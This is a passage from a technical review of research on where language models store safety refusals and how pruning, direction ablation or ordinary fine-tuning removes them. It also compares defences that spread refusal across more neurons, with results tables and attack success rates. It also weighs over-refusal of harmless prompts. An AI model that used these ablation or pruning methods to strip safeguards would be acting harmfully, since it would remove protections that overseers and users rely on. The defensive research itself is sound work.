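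The more serious problem is how Chen and colleagues trained their models. They did not let every weight change. They used (IA)³, a method that leaves the weights alone and learns one multiplier for each neuron:

aᵢ′ = sᵢaᵢ

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and sᵢ is the learned number. They applied it only in the feed-forward layers, so training adjusted about 0.005% as many values as full-parameter training would. They chose it for a good reason: if the weights stay fixed, neuron 500 means the same thing before and after, and comparing its activations makes sense. But they acknowledge that developers often train all the weights and that the effect of this on safety neurons is unknown.

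The training method may have produced some of the sparsity. (IA)³ can scale existing neurons up or down, but it can't give a neuron a new role or change how attention moves information between tokens. Every change it makes goes through the feed-forward neurons, so copying all of their activations would reproduce the safer model exactly. The experiment could only measure how many neurons it takes to come close. After full-parameter training, part of the safety gain might be in the attention layers, and copying feed-forward activations wouldn't fully reproduce it.

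Chen and colleagues also trained five versions with different random seeds and found that the safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. They conclude that these neurons already exist in the pretrained model and that safety training uses them. That is plausible, but they trained with (IA)³, which can do little other than use existing neurons.

This result is therefore weak evidence about full-parameter training. It is better evidence about restricted updates, and it shows that at least one very small update produces refusals that depend largely on a few percent of the neurons.

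### Why different methods find different neurons

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reports that neurons located by other methods, including SN-Tune from Zhao and colleagues, had little effect in this copying test. Copying those neurons typically restored between −10% and 30% of the safety gain, where a negative value means the answers became less safe.

The other methods did not necessarily find the wrong neurons. Silencing the neurons that Zhao and colleagues found did disable most refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so those neurons clearly mattered in that model. But silencing only shows whether a model needs certain neurons in order to refuse. Copying tests whether those neurons are enough to make another model refuse, and they may not be, even if the first model needs them.

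The copying test may also have favoured Chen and colleagues' method. They trained and searched only the feed-forward layers, while Zhao and colleagues find most of their safety neurons in the attention layers. Chen and colleagues' safety training did not directly change the attention layers, so neurons there are unlikely to carry much of its effect.

The methods may differ most in how they treat neurons that serve more than one purpose. Chen and colleagues also trained copies of their models to be more helpful, and found that about 15,000 of the neurons important for safety were also important for helpfulness. These neurons served both goals, but with different activations. When they copied the activations from the helpful Llama-2 into the safe one, its helpfulness score rose by 9.3 and its cost score, which is higher for less safe models, rose by 9.7. Copying from the safe model into the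 helpful one lowered the cost score by 12.9 and helpfulness by 3.5.

A search like that of Wei and colleagues would exclude many of these neurons by design, because ordinary instructions need them as well. It finds parts that can be removed with little harm to other abilities, whereas Chen and colleagues find parts whose activity safety training changed, whatever else those parts do. The two results, 3% of weights and 5% of neurons, therefore describe different things and may have little overlap, so they don't replicate each other.

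Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, checked more systematically whether such searches agree. They applied four methods, which pick out anything from single weights to whole layers, to four families of models with ten safety datasets. They measured agreement between two regions A and B by the size of what they share divided by the size of everything in either:

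IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two regions that each cover 3% of a model and share half their weights have an IoU of 1.5/4.5, or 0.33. Two random regions of that size would have an IoU of about 0.015. Li and colleagues found only low to moderate overlap. It fell considerably further when they refined the regions with data on ordinary abilities, the step that produced the 3% figure for Llama-2.

Low overlap could mean that the searches are unreliable, or that someone can break a model's refusals in many places. If removing any one of ten different sets of weights disables refusal, then refusal depends on all ten, and the model is fragile even though its safety is spread widely. Overlap figures aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, but either one makes it harder to claim that one particular 3% of a model holds its safety.

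Some of the small sets that searches find do seem to matter for more than one kind of prompt. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that a very small group of neurons affects refusals across several languages, and that suppressing or activating safety neurons in a single language changes refusal in that language. The single refusal direction is similar, but it is found in a model's activations instead of its weights.

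### Are safety directions separate from general ability?

Even if refusal depends on only a few directions, later training is no less likely to disturb it if other tasks also use those directions. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and did not find any.

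They compared the weights of a base model with those of its publicly released aligned version and, for each matrix, took the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. Alignment also teaches a model to be helpful, so they repeated this with base models that they had fine-tuned only on safe answers to risky questions. If either set of directions encodes safety specifically, harmful fine-tuning should affect it differently from harmless fine-tuning.

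They then fine-tuned the safe models on one of two datasets: 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. If the columns of U are the main alignment directions and Δ is the change from this later training, then UUᵀΔ is the part of the change that lies along them, and

E = ‖UUᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

is its share of the total. (The double bars stand for the size of a matrix: the squared size is the sum of its squared entries.) An E of 0 means that later training left these directions alone.

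For both mathematics and harmful data, E rose linearly with the number of directions in U, whether those were alignment directions or random ones. If U held a quarter of all directions, about a quarter of the change from later training lay along them. This is discouraging for the hypothesis that storing safety separately protects it, because training on mathematics changed the model along the supposed safety directions about as much as chance would predict.

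Ponkshe and colleagues next kept only the part of each change from later training that lay along the alignment directions. This usually preserved more of the training's effect than keeping the same amount along random directions. Mathematics training improved the model's mathematics more, and harmful training made it more harmful. They conclude that any change along the alignment directions has a large effect on behaviour, good or bad.

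The extra effect of the alignment directions could be small. With three-quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 using the alignment directions, against 3.55 and 3.56 using two kinds of random directions. The smallest Qwen model scored 1.90 against 1.92 and 1.83, which is no clear difference. In another experiment, one-fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Removing the part of the change along the alignment directions made the model less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Removing the part along random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered accuracy less.

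They also compared the safety, harmful and mathematics updates with one another. The safety and harmful updates were never the most similar pair, and in some cases they were the least similar, although one might expect both kinds of training to use the same directions and push opposite ways. This fits the freezing experiment, in which fine-tuning could end refusal without changing the weights that supported it.

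Wei and colleagues, by contrast, did find directions they could remove with little harm to other abilities, but only after excluding everything that ordinary instructions also rely on. When they removed just the single direction most important for refusal from each matrix, accuracy fell to 0.38, about the level of guessing. That agrees with what Ponkshe and colleagues found for the largest directions. Ponkshe and colleagues did not exclude what ordinary instructions rely on, so their results don't rule out a smaller set of directions specific to safety.

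Their results do undermine the common practice of locating safety by looking for the biggest changes that safety training makes. They also give more reason to doubt that the low overlap Mou and colleagues measured will keep later training away from the directions that safety depends on.

### A narrow bottleneck and a wide representation

A behaviour can depend on a few components even when information about it is spread across the network. The clearest evidence comes from a side experiment by Wei and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones, and for more than half of the heads it was right over 95% of the time. Yet pruning the heads with the best classifiers disabled refusal less effectively than removing the separated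 weights, so a head can contain information about harmfulness without much affecting what the model does.

Chen and colleagues found the same gap. They used neuron activations to predict whether Llama-2's answer would be harmful before the model wrote anything. The predictions were right 79.4% of the time with 1,500 safety neurons and 78.8% with 1,500 random ones. Random neurons held nearly as much information about safety as safety neurons did, even though copying them had no effect on it.

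A toy model shows how both can be true. Suppose that 1,000 neurons each have an activation of 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and that the model refuses when

r = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₁₀₀₀h₁₀₀₀

is above 0.5. Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is how strongly it feeds into refusal. Let v₇ be 1 and all the others 0. A classifier could read harmfulness off any of the 1,000 neurons, but silencing neuron 7 ends refusal and silencing the other 999 changes nothing. Neuron 7 is the bottleneck. If every vᵢ were 0.001 instead, the model would give the same answers to every request, and someone would have to silence at least 500 neurons to stop it refusing.

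These two versions represent harmfulness equally widely and differ only in how they connect it to refusal. So a classifier's success is almost no help in predicting how easily pruning will remove refusal. Finding a bottleneck also doesn't show that the model recognizes harm in only one place. After neuron 7 is gone, 999 others still carry the information, and a developer might restore refusal by connecting it to one of them.

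Claims that a set of neurons explains safety also depend on which neurons researchers choose. Some researchers have proposed that preference training makes a model less toxic by reducing the activity of a small group of neurons that promote toxic words. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) found that these neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect, depending on the model. The rest came from shifts spread across many other neurons.

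That looks like the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found, which may be because the two groups selected neurons differently. Yang and colleagues tested neurons with a recognizable link to toxic language, while Chen and colleagues took whichever neurons had changed most. Chen and colleagues found that their top safety neurons promote food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, and nothing about safety. So a few percent of the neurons can account for much of the effect even if those with an obvious meaning account for little of it. Reducing toxic language is also a different task from refusing harmful requests, so the percentages need not match.

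The distinction suggests why full-parameter training might produce an unintended bottleneck. If a pretrained model already represents harmfulness in many places, refusal training mainly has to connect that information to a refusal. One strong connection is enough to lower the loss, and once the model refuses reliably, adding a second would barely lower it further. In the toy model, the version with one connection and the version with 1,000 have the same loss. A restricted update has fewer ways to lower the same loss, so it may produce a similar bottleneck or a narrower one. Testing this would require training the same base model both ways until the two versions refused equally well, then comparing how much of each had to be removed before it stopped refusing. None of these studies made that comparison.

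## Is safety harder to prune or ablate when more of the network carries it?

Suppose a model refuses a request when its refusal score is above zero, and the neurons that produce the score contribute equally to a total of 1. If there are 4 of these neurons, removing them brings the score to zero. If there are 400, each adds 0.0025, and removing 4 leaves a score of 0.99, so the model still refuses.

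Real neurons contribute unequally, and someone trying to remove refusals will go for the largest contributors. Xie and colleagues derive a limit on the damage. If r is the score and cⱼ is the contribution of neuron j, then after the removal of any K neurons the score is still at least

r − √(K Σⱼ cⱼ²)

This holds because K numbers can add up to at most √K times the square root of the sum of their squares. The sum of squares measures concentration and, for a given total, is smallest when all the neurons contribute equally. If 4 neurons contribute equally, the sum of squares is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so removing all 4 could leave 1 − √(4 × 0.25) = 0. If 400 do, it is 0.0025, and removing 4 leaves at least 1 − √(4 × 0.0025) = 0.9. The true figure is 0.99, so the limit is cautious.

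The formula assumes that removing one neuron leaves the contributions of the others unchanged. In a network with many layers, later neurons take their input from earlier ones, so removing one neuron can weaken or strengthen the contributions of many others. Xie and colleagues therefore offer the formula as an explanation of their results, not as a guarantee.

### Narrow and broad training under pruning

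Xie and colleagues compared several kinds of safety training on nine language models. SN-Tune trains only the safety neurons. A broad method they call RLHF-Safety trains the model to behave safely without treating any neurons specially. They also tested two methods meant to spread refusal over more neurons, SafeNeuron (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and their own distributed safety alignment (DSA).

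They put 313 harmful requests to each model, then removed about 3,700 feed-forward neurons linked to refusal and repeated the requests. They searched for these neurons separately in every model, so a model would not seem more robust just because its refusal neurons were in a different place. The table shows how many requests some of the models answered before and after pruning.

| Model | Original | SN-Tune | Broad training | SafeNeuron | DSA |
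|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 → 248 | 59 → 252 | 5 → 175 | 1 → 137 | 1 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 → 279 | 16 → 273 | 0 → 245 | 0 → 183 | 0 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 → 270 | 6 → 258 | 0 → 255 | 0 → 56 | 0 → 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 176 | 7 → 166 | 2 → 22 | 1 → 20 | 0 → 7 |
| Llama 8B | 0 → 221 | 1 → 214 | 1 → 142 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 7 |
| Gemma-7B | 0 → 62 | 3 → 211 | 0 → 23 | 0 → 23 | 0 → 11 |
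| Phi-4 | 1 → 273 | 1 → 272 | 1 → 128 | 1 → 69 | 0 → 3 |

After pruning, Llama-3.2-3B answered 166 requests with SN-Tune, 22 with broad training and 7 with DSA. This is weaker evidence that narrow training is fragile than it appears, because SN-Tune had hardly changed the model before pruning. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SN-Tune lowered the number of harmful answers before pruning from 60 to 59, while broad training lowered it to 5. The SN-Tune column therefore mostly repeats the result for the original model, and the comparison is between models that were not equally safe before pruning.

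Zhao and colleagues had reported much larger gains. In their tests, SN-Tune cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average ASR across plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak from 65.5% to 2.0%. They scored answers by looking for keywords, whereas Xie and colleagues used a model to judge answers and had people review its judgments. The scoring method alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in results.

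The training may have been too light for the new models. Zhao and colleagues used 50 examples, one pass through them and a very low learning rate (the size of each training step). They found that a lower rate failed to teach refusal and a higher rate or more passes ruined the model's general ability. Xie and colleagues kept the published settings for every method they compared with their own method, DSA, which they trained on 2,000 harmful requests for two to five passes. It is also possible that SN-Tune picks neurons with little influence on refusal, as the copying test in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* suggested.

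Another result from Xie and colleagues is hard to reconcile with either explanation. On XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a computer process), SN-Tune raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of the unsafe prompts from 76.5% to 95.0% and of the harmless ones from 4.0% to 36.8%. Yet the tuned model answered 16 of the 313 harmful requests and the original answered 14, although a model that refuses so much more often should have answered fewer.

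Gemma-7B is the only model on which SN-Tune seems to have made refusal much easier to prune. Pruning raised the number of requests answered from 3 to 211 for the tuned model, and from 0 to 62 for the original. We would expect this if narrow training makes safety easier to remove. But the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because it comes from a single model, and the Gemma results for broad training and SafeNeuron are identical in every pruning test, which might be a copying error.

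The advantage of broad training also depends on how the testers choose which neurons to remove. Xie and colleagues ran two further pruning tests on Llama-3.2-3B, each removing 3,700 neurons picked in a different way. The SN-Tune model answered 304 and 303 requests, the broadly trained one 305 and 304, and DSA 15 and 9, so the large gap between narrow and broad training disappeared. These experiments show that ordinary broad training can leave refusal very easy to prune, as it did on Qwen2.5-7B, but they don't show that narrower safety training is easier to prune away.

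Pruning tests can't distinguish stronger refusal from refusal spread across more neurons unless they include suitable controls. Even if two models answer no harmful requests before pruning, one may refuse more strongly than the other. Suppose a model refuses when its score is above 0.5, and ten neurons each add 0.1. It still refuses after losing four neurons, because the score is 0.6, but not after losing five. If further training doubles each neuron's contribution, the model still refuses after losing seven. Its refusal is now harder to prune away, although it depends on the same ten neurons.

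### Training the model to refuse without its safety neurons

SafeNeuron, DSA, *NeuronGuard* and *Addition by Subtraction* all start from a model that already refuses. They locate the neurons it relies on to refuse, then train it so that other neurons learn to produce refusals too.

SafeNeuron locates the safety neurons once and freezes them during preference optimization. Since their weights can't change, anything new the model learns about safety has to go into other neurons. Wei and colleagues also froze safety weights, but during later fine-tuning, to protect safety the model already had. SafeNeuron likely has a weakness, which is that the frozen neurons stay active during training. If they already make the model refuse, the loss is low and training changes the other neurons little.

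DSA switches the neurons off instead. It estimates how much switching off each feed-forward neuron would raise the refusal loss, and ranks the neurons of all layers together. It then holds the top 8,000 at zero while training the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Training changes only the feed-forward weights, which still make up about three-quarters of the model. After training, DSA switches the neurons back on.

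Masking the top neurons might simply move refusal to another small group, so DSA adds dropout. At each training step it sets every remaining activation to zero with probability p = 0.15 and divides the ones that survive by 0.85, which keeps the average the same. The refusal score now varies at random around its usual value, with variance

(p / (1 − p)) Σⱼ cⱼ²

The standard deviation is about 0.21 in the example with 4 neurons and about 0.021 with 400. A drop in the score raises the loss by more than an equal rise lowers it, so random variation raises the average loss. The model can reduce that variation by spreading refusal over more neurons.

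*NeuronGuard* repeats the search during training, because the neurons that matter change as the model learns. It is meant for a developer who is fine-tuning a model on some task, such as judging whether film reviews are positive. Every 200 steps, it trains a simple classifier in each layer to tell 750 harmful prompts from 750 harmless ones, and selects the 5% of neurons that point most strongly to harm. The safety loss then has three parts:

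L = L_normal + L_silenced + KL(p_silenced ‖ p_normal)

L_normal is the refusal loss with all the neurons working, and L_silenced is the refusal loss with the selected neurons set to zero. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the output probabilities differ between the two cases, so training also pushes the model to behave the same with and without those neurons. Once other neurons have learned to produce refusals, the next search finds them and silences them too.

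The gradients for the developer's task and the safety loss often push the weights in opposing directions. When they do, NeuronGuard picks one gradient at random, g₁, and removes the part that opposes the other, g₂, using the same kind of projection as Sun and colleagues. For example, if g₁ is (1, 1) and g₂ is (−1, 0), the corrected g₁ is (0, 1), which no longer opposes g₂. NeuronGuard picks at random so that the same goal's gradient isn't always the one corrected.

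NeuronGuard does all of this with LoRA at rank 32, so a safety update restricted to low rank can still make refusal less dependent on a small group of neurons.

*Addition by Subtraction* removes the safety neurons gradually. It first identifies about 5% of the neurons in two of the three feed-forward matrices as safety neurons, ranks them by importance and freezes them. Then it sets the most important group to zero and trains the model by preference optimization to refuse without them. It removes another group after each fixed number of steps until all of them are gone. Finally, it restores the neurons with their old weights, so the finished model has both its original way of refusing and whatever it learned while they were gone.

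The method removes safety neurons gradually for two reasons. Removing them all at once eliminates most of the model's refusals, and teaching them again would take more data and training. It also reduces some of the model's general ability, which further training may not restore. The method needs only 1,000 preference pairs about safety and 1,000 harmless examples.

### How much of the gain comes from spreading refusal?

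The table shows the improvements that *Addition by Subtraction* reports on four models. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how specific and convincing the harmful answers are, averaged over 313 requests, so it is not the share of requests answered.

| Model | Pruning with the search used in training | Pruning with a different search | Direction ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
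| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The two columns on the right matter most, because the method was not trained against those tests. A defence can do well on one pruning test and badly on another. Circuit Breaker, an earlier defence that diverts a model's internal states when they turn harmful, kept Llama-3-8B's score to 0.16 in the first kind of pruning test but left it at 0.79 in the second.

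Some of the improvement comes from more safety training. On Gemma-2-2B, the same preference training with no neurons removed lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52. Removing random neurons along the way gave 0.50, removing all the safety neurons at the start gave 0.38, and the full method gave 0.23. About 40% of the drop therefore came from the training itself, and the rest depended on which neurons were removed and when. This is fairly good evidence that training the model without its safety neurons has an effect of its own, though the controls cover only one small model.

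The controls for DSA give less support to its explanation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method reduced the number of requests answered after pruning from 279 to 9. But when Xie and colleagues tried plain fine-tuning, masking alone and dropout alone, each version answered between 21 and 38. Plain fine-tuning achieved at least 89% of the reduction, though it did nothing to spread refusal.

It also did far better than the other broad method, which left the model answering 245 requests. Both methods trained safety broadly without masking, so the training data, the number of steps or some other part of the recipe must matter a great deal. Perhaps DSA's recipe mostly strengthens refusal, and masking and dropout add a smaller benefit. Whatever the reason, a model's safety can become much harder to prune away without any special effort to distribute it.

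Xie and colleagues have more direct evidence that DSA spreads refusal. They repeatedly found and removed the neurons that currently mattered most until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. The original Qwen2.5-7B reached that point after losing 183 neurons, and the DSA version after losing 8,004. But they didn't report the same count for plain fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much of this 44-fold difference comes from masking and dropout.

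*NeuronGuard* tests the effect of its repeated searches. After pruning, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to classify film reviews had an ASR of 89% with no defence, 22% with SafeNeuron and 4% with NeuronGuard. NeuronGuard's ASR rose to 29% when it searched only once, at the start, as SafeNeuron does. The repeated searches seem to account for most of its advantage over SafeNeuron. The SafeNeuron figures here and in the tests by Xie and colleagues come from researchers proposing a rival method, who may not have used SafeNeuron as effectively as possible.

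NeuronGuard also comes with a theorem, but the theorem doesn't support the idea of redundancy. It assumes that an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons with probability α, independently of the others, and that exploiting one is enough. The chance of success is then

1 − (1 − α)ˢ

The case for NeuronGuard rests on its experiments, because its theorem has two problems. The theorem concludes that silencing some of the neurons lowers an upper limit on the attack success rate, because it lowers s. But the finished model runs with all its neurons switched on, so an attacker can use the silenced ones again. The formula also implies that extra safety neurons make an attack easier. If α is 0.1, the chance of success is 10% with one neuron and 19% with two. If the neurons are redundant, the attacker should have to defeat both, which would have a 1% chance.

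### Over-refusal and lost ability

A model that refuses everything would pass any pruning test. Xie and colleagues came close to producing one when they masked only 1,000 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. In the main pruning test, the model answered none of the 313 harmful requests and only 32.5% of harmless ones. It answered 168 harmful requests in a different pruning test, so its refusals did not reliably survive pruning.

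With 8,000 masked neurons, the model answered every harmless request in the same check. On XSTest, it refused 4.8% of harmless prompts and 99.5% of unsafe ones, compared with 4.0% and 76.5% for the original model. Its scores on science questions and grade-school mathematics rose. Xie and colleagues chose 8,000 after comparing five settings on the same pruning tests, so the reported results are probably slightly better than a new test would show.

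After the main pruning test, the DSA version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 80.7% before, and still answered all the harmless requests. So it gave few harmful answers because it refused, not because pruning had broken it.

*Addition by Subtraction* reports wrongful refusal rates of 1% to 4% on XSTest. But the training data included 150 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, and the test used the other 100, so the models had been trained on very similar questions. The effects on general ability were mostly small. The largest losses were 3.7 points on science questions for Llama-3-8B and 3.2 points on MMLU for Llama-3.2-3B. All four models improved by 9 to 14 points on a test of truthfulness.

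*NeuronGuard* lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics to 58%, compared with 65% without the defence. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 3 points, and both models lost between 1 and 4 points on simpler classification tasks. Classification scores don't measure how often a model refuses harmless questions, because a model has little reason to refuse to classify a film review.

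### Attackers who know about the defence

Someone who knows that a developer has spread refusal over more neurons can remove more of them. *Addition by Subtraction* tested this by raising the number of pruning rounds from 5 to 15, which removed 15% of the searched neurons in total. With the defense, the harm score rose from 0.11 to 0.25 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.13 to 0.29 on Qwen3-4B. The undefended models had already scored 0.81 and 0.79 after 5 rounds.

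Xie and colleagues instead searched the DSA version of Qwen2.5-7B for neurons to prune again after each round of pruning. After they had removed 10,191 neurons over three rounds, the model answered 39 of the 313 requests, or 12%. They found a different set of neurons in each round, spread over different layers. This is good evidence against the idea that DSA just moves refusal from one small group of neurons to another.

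*NeuronGuard* reports that its models also resisted repeated pruning and a search for safety neurons that its own simple classifiers would miss. These attackers all know about the defence, but they all attack it by deleting neurons, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it resists other kinds of intervention.

### Many neurons can share one direction

How well DSA protects safety depends on the kind of intervention. The DSA version of Qwen2.5-7B answered only 9 of the 313 requests after losing 3,700 neurons, but it answered 289 when Xie and colleagues instead ablated a single refusal direction, close to the original's 299. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, DSA also resisted direction ablation, answering 17 requests compared with the original's 133.

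A small calculation shows how a model can resist one and not the other. Each feed-forward neuron adds a list of numbers to the running total that passes through the layers. Suppose 400 neurons each add u/400, where u is a direction of length 1 that leads to refusal. Together they add u. Removing 4 neurons leaves 0.99u, but ablating the direction leaves

u − u(uᵀu) = 0

because uᵀu is 1. The 400 neurons back each other up only if some of them add something outside u. If half of them wrote along another direction at right angles to u that also led to refusal, half of the total would survive. DSA masks neurons without regard to the directions they write along, so nothing in its training forces them to differ in this way.

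*Addition by Subtraction* doesn't target directions either, but it made all four of its models more resistant to direction ablation. Nobody has shown why it worked when DSA failed on Qwen2.5-7B. The two studies used different models, training data and kinds of safety training.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, train for this kind of redundancy directly. They first find a direction whose ablation stops the model refusing. They then ablate that direction in every layer while training the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model. In each later round, they find another direction, ablate it along with the earlier ones and train again. After ten rounds, the model has had to learn to refuse without any of the ten directions, and they switch the ablation off.

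Ablating all ten directions in the finished Llama-3-8B raised its ASR from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model, each training round ablated only the newest direction, so the model could fall back on earlier ones. Several of this model's directions could trigger refusal by themselves, but ablating all ten raised its ASR to 97%. A model can therefore have many refusal directions and still stop refusing when all of them are ablated. The 1% result is weaker evidence about newly found directions, because the model was trained to do without these ten.

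It is also unclear how the model still refuses after the ten directions are removed. Directions six to ten were hardly active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught the model a way of refusing that a search for directions doesn't find. The training also made some models refuse more harmless prompts. Llama-2-7B's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 72% to 46%, while Llama-3-8B's fell only from 98% to 92%.

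Coalson and Hong repeated the training with LoRA at rank 128, which trains about 5% as many values as the full model has. On two models, jailbreak resistance and general accuracy were within about 0.6 percentage points of full-parameter training. They tested this with jailbreaks, not direction ablation, so the comparison doesn't directly show that LoRA built the same redundancy. *NeuronGuard* is better evidence because it tested its LoRA-trained models against pruning. Together, these results make it hard to argue that low-rank safety training must leave refusal in a few neurons. But both studies used ranks well above 1 and, unlike ordinary LoRA training, both forced the model to refuse with parts of it missing.

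### Deleting neurons is different from training them

Pruning removes some neurons completely and leaves the others as they were. Later fine-tuning can change every weight a little, so it doesn't have to disable the neurons one at a time. Suppose the refusal score is

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each activation xⱼ is 1 on a harmful request and each weight wⱼ is 1/n, so that r is 1. To bring r down to zero by changing all the weights equally, training has to lower each one by 1/n. The total distance the weights move, in the usual geometric sense, is

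√(n × (1/n)²) = 1/√n

With 4 neurons the distance is 0.5, and with 400 it is 0.05. The second model is far harder to prune, but it loses its refusals after a tenth as much movement.

The answer changes if the spread-out model has weaker activations instead of smaller weights. If each xⱼ is 1/n and each wⱼ is 1, r is still 1, but every weight has to fall by 1 to bring r to 0. The distance is then √n, or 2 for 4 neurons and 20 for 400, so spreading refusal makes it harder to train away. Pruning 4 neurons lowers the score by 1% in both 400-neuron versions, so a pruning test can't show which version a real model resembles.

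Fine-tuning can also change whatever the refusal neurons have in common. If all 400 respond to one signal from an earlier layer, changing that signal affects them all. Silencing neurons during training creates no particular pressure to duplicate that signal unless the silenced neurons carry it.

Researchers therefore have to test whether redundancy survives later training, and most work on spreading refusal has not done so. *Addition by Subtraction* explicitly excludes attackers who fine-tune the model. Xie and colleagues tested pruning and ablation but no later fine-tuning. *NeuronGuard* fine-tunes on ordinary tasks, but the safety training runs at the same time and can correct any damage as it occurs. That helps a developer who controls the whole process, but it doesn't show what happens when a customer trains the finished model on other data without the defence. Zhao and colleagues did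 test this kind of later training, on the variant of SN-Tune that keeps safety neurons separate from those for general abilities.

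## Why does ordinary fine-tuning wear safety away?

If a model's refusals depend on only a few directions in its weights, later training on something else ought to miss them. Think of that training as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each of the model's n weights. The arrow's squared length is the sum of the squares of its n components. An arrow with a random direction favours none of them, so each component accounts on average for 1/n of the total, and any d perpendicular directions chosen in advance account for d/n. With 8 safety directions and 8 billion weights, that is

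8 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

so only one part in a billion of the update's squared length would fall where it could do harm.

A small amount of ordinary training can remove most of a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the released versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with safer versions of each that they made using either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples. They trained all the weights of every version on 100 random examples from Alpaca, which took about 25 steps. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, before and after this training.

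| Extra safety training | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 → 75.4 | 7.3 → 63.6 |
| 256 examples | 0 → 85.7 | 0 → 72.4 |
| About 10,000 examples | 0 → 59.6 | 0 → 67.5 |

The extra safety training reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, but the gain didn't last through ordinary fine-tuning. The versions trained with 256 extra examples ended up less safe than the released models. A Llama model that learned to refuse through preference optimization did no better, and its ASR rose from 0% to 67%.

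The models also lost some general ability. In the versions trained with 256 safety examples, Qwen's MMLU score fell from 74.0 to 70.9, while Llama's fell from 66.5 to 52.5, losing about a third of its margin above random guessing. Qwen is therefore better evidence that ordinary fine-tuning damages refusal in particular.

The one-in-a-billion calculation must be wrong, possibly because it assumes that safety has a few directions of its own. Ponkshe and colleagues found no such directions in the weights, and they also report that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping representations. If safety is that entangled with everything else the model does, it isn't confined to a few directions that later training would probably miss.

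Real updates aren't random either. For a single weight matrix and a single training example, the gradient has the form δvᵀ, where v is the input to the matrix and δ is the error signal that comes back from the output. The cosine between two such gradients is the cosine between their inputs times the cosine between their error signals. Suppose an Alpaca example and a refusal have inputs with a cosine of 0.5 and error signals with a cosine of 0.1. Two pieces of English text passing through the same layer can easily be that similar. Their gradients have a cosine of 0.05, so 0.0025 of the squared length of one lies along the other. For a random direction in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the figure would be about 0.00000006.

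Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, studied training on losses with a few steep directions and many flat ones. The gradient's alignment with the steep directions first fell, then rose and stayed high. The steep directions of the training loss need not be the ones refusal depends on, but the result is another reason not to assume that updates point in random directions.

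The choice of fine-tuning data affects how much safety is lost, but choosing well did not come close to preventing the damage. Guo and colleagues tested whether a few examples do most of the harm because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. They trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that least resembled harmful data. For the version with 256 safety examples, ASR after training was 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. A second selection method gave 61.8%, but on the version with 10,000 safety examples it did worse than random selection, at 70.6% against 63.4%.

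In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues look at the original safety data instead. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes their explanation as similarity between the safety data and the later fine-tuning data. It also lists several other explanations, including that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

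### How training can curve toward safety

A theory published in February 2026 accepts that later training may start out missing the safety directions, and tries to show that it will bend toward them anyway. The theory measures lost safety by how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the aligned model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small change Δ in the weights,

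loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute F, one takes the gradient s of the log-probability of an answer, forms the matrix ssᵀ, and averages over harmful requests and the answers the model would give to them. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the model's answers react to a move in that direction. If one eigenvalue is 100 and another is 0.01, a move of length 0.1 costs 0.5 along the first direction and 0.00005 along the second.

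The formula has no term proportional to Δ because the divergence is zero at the aligned model and can't be negative, so it has a minimum there. This assumes that the aligned model already behaves ideally. An appendix uses a weaker assumption instead, but that assumption still includes the minimum.

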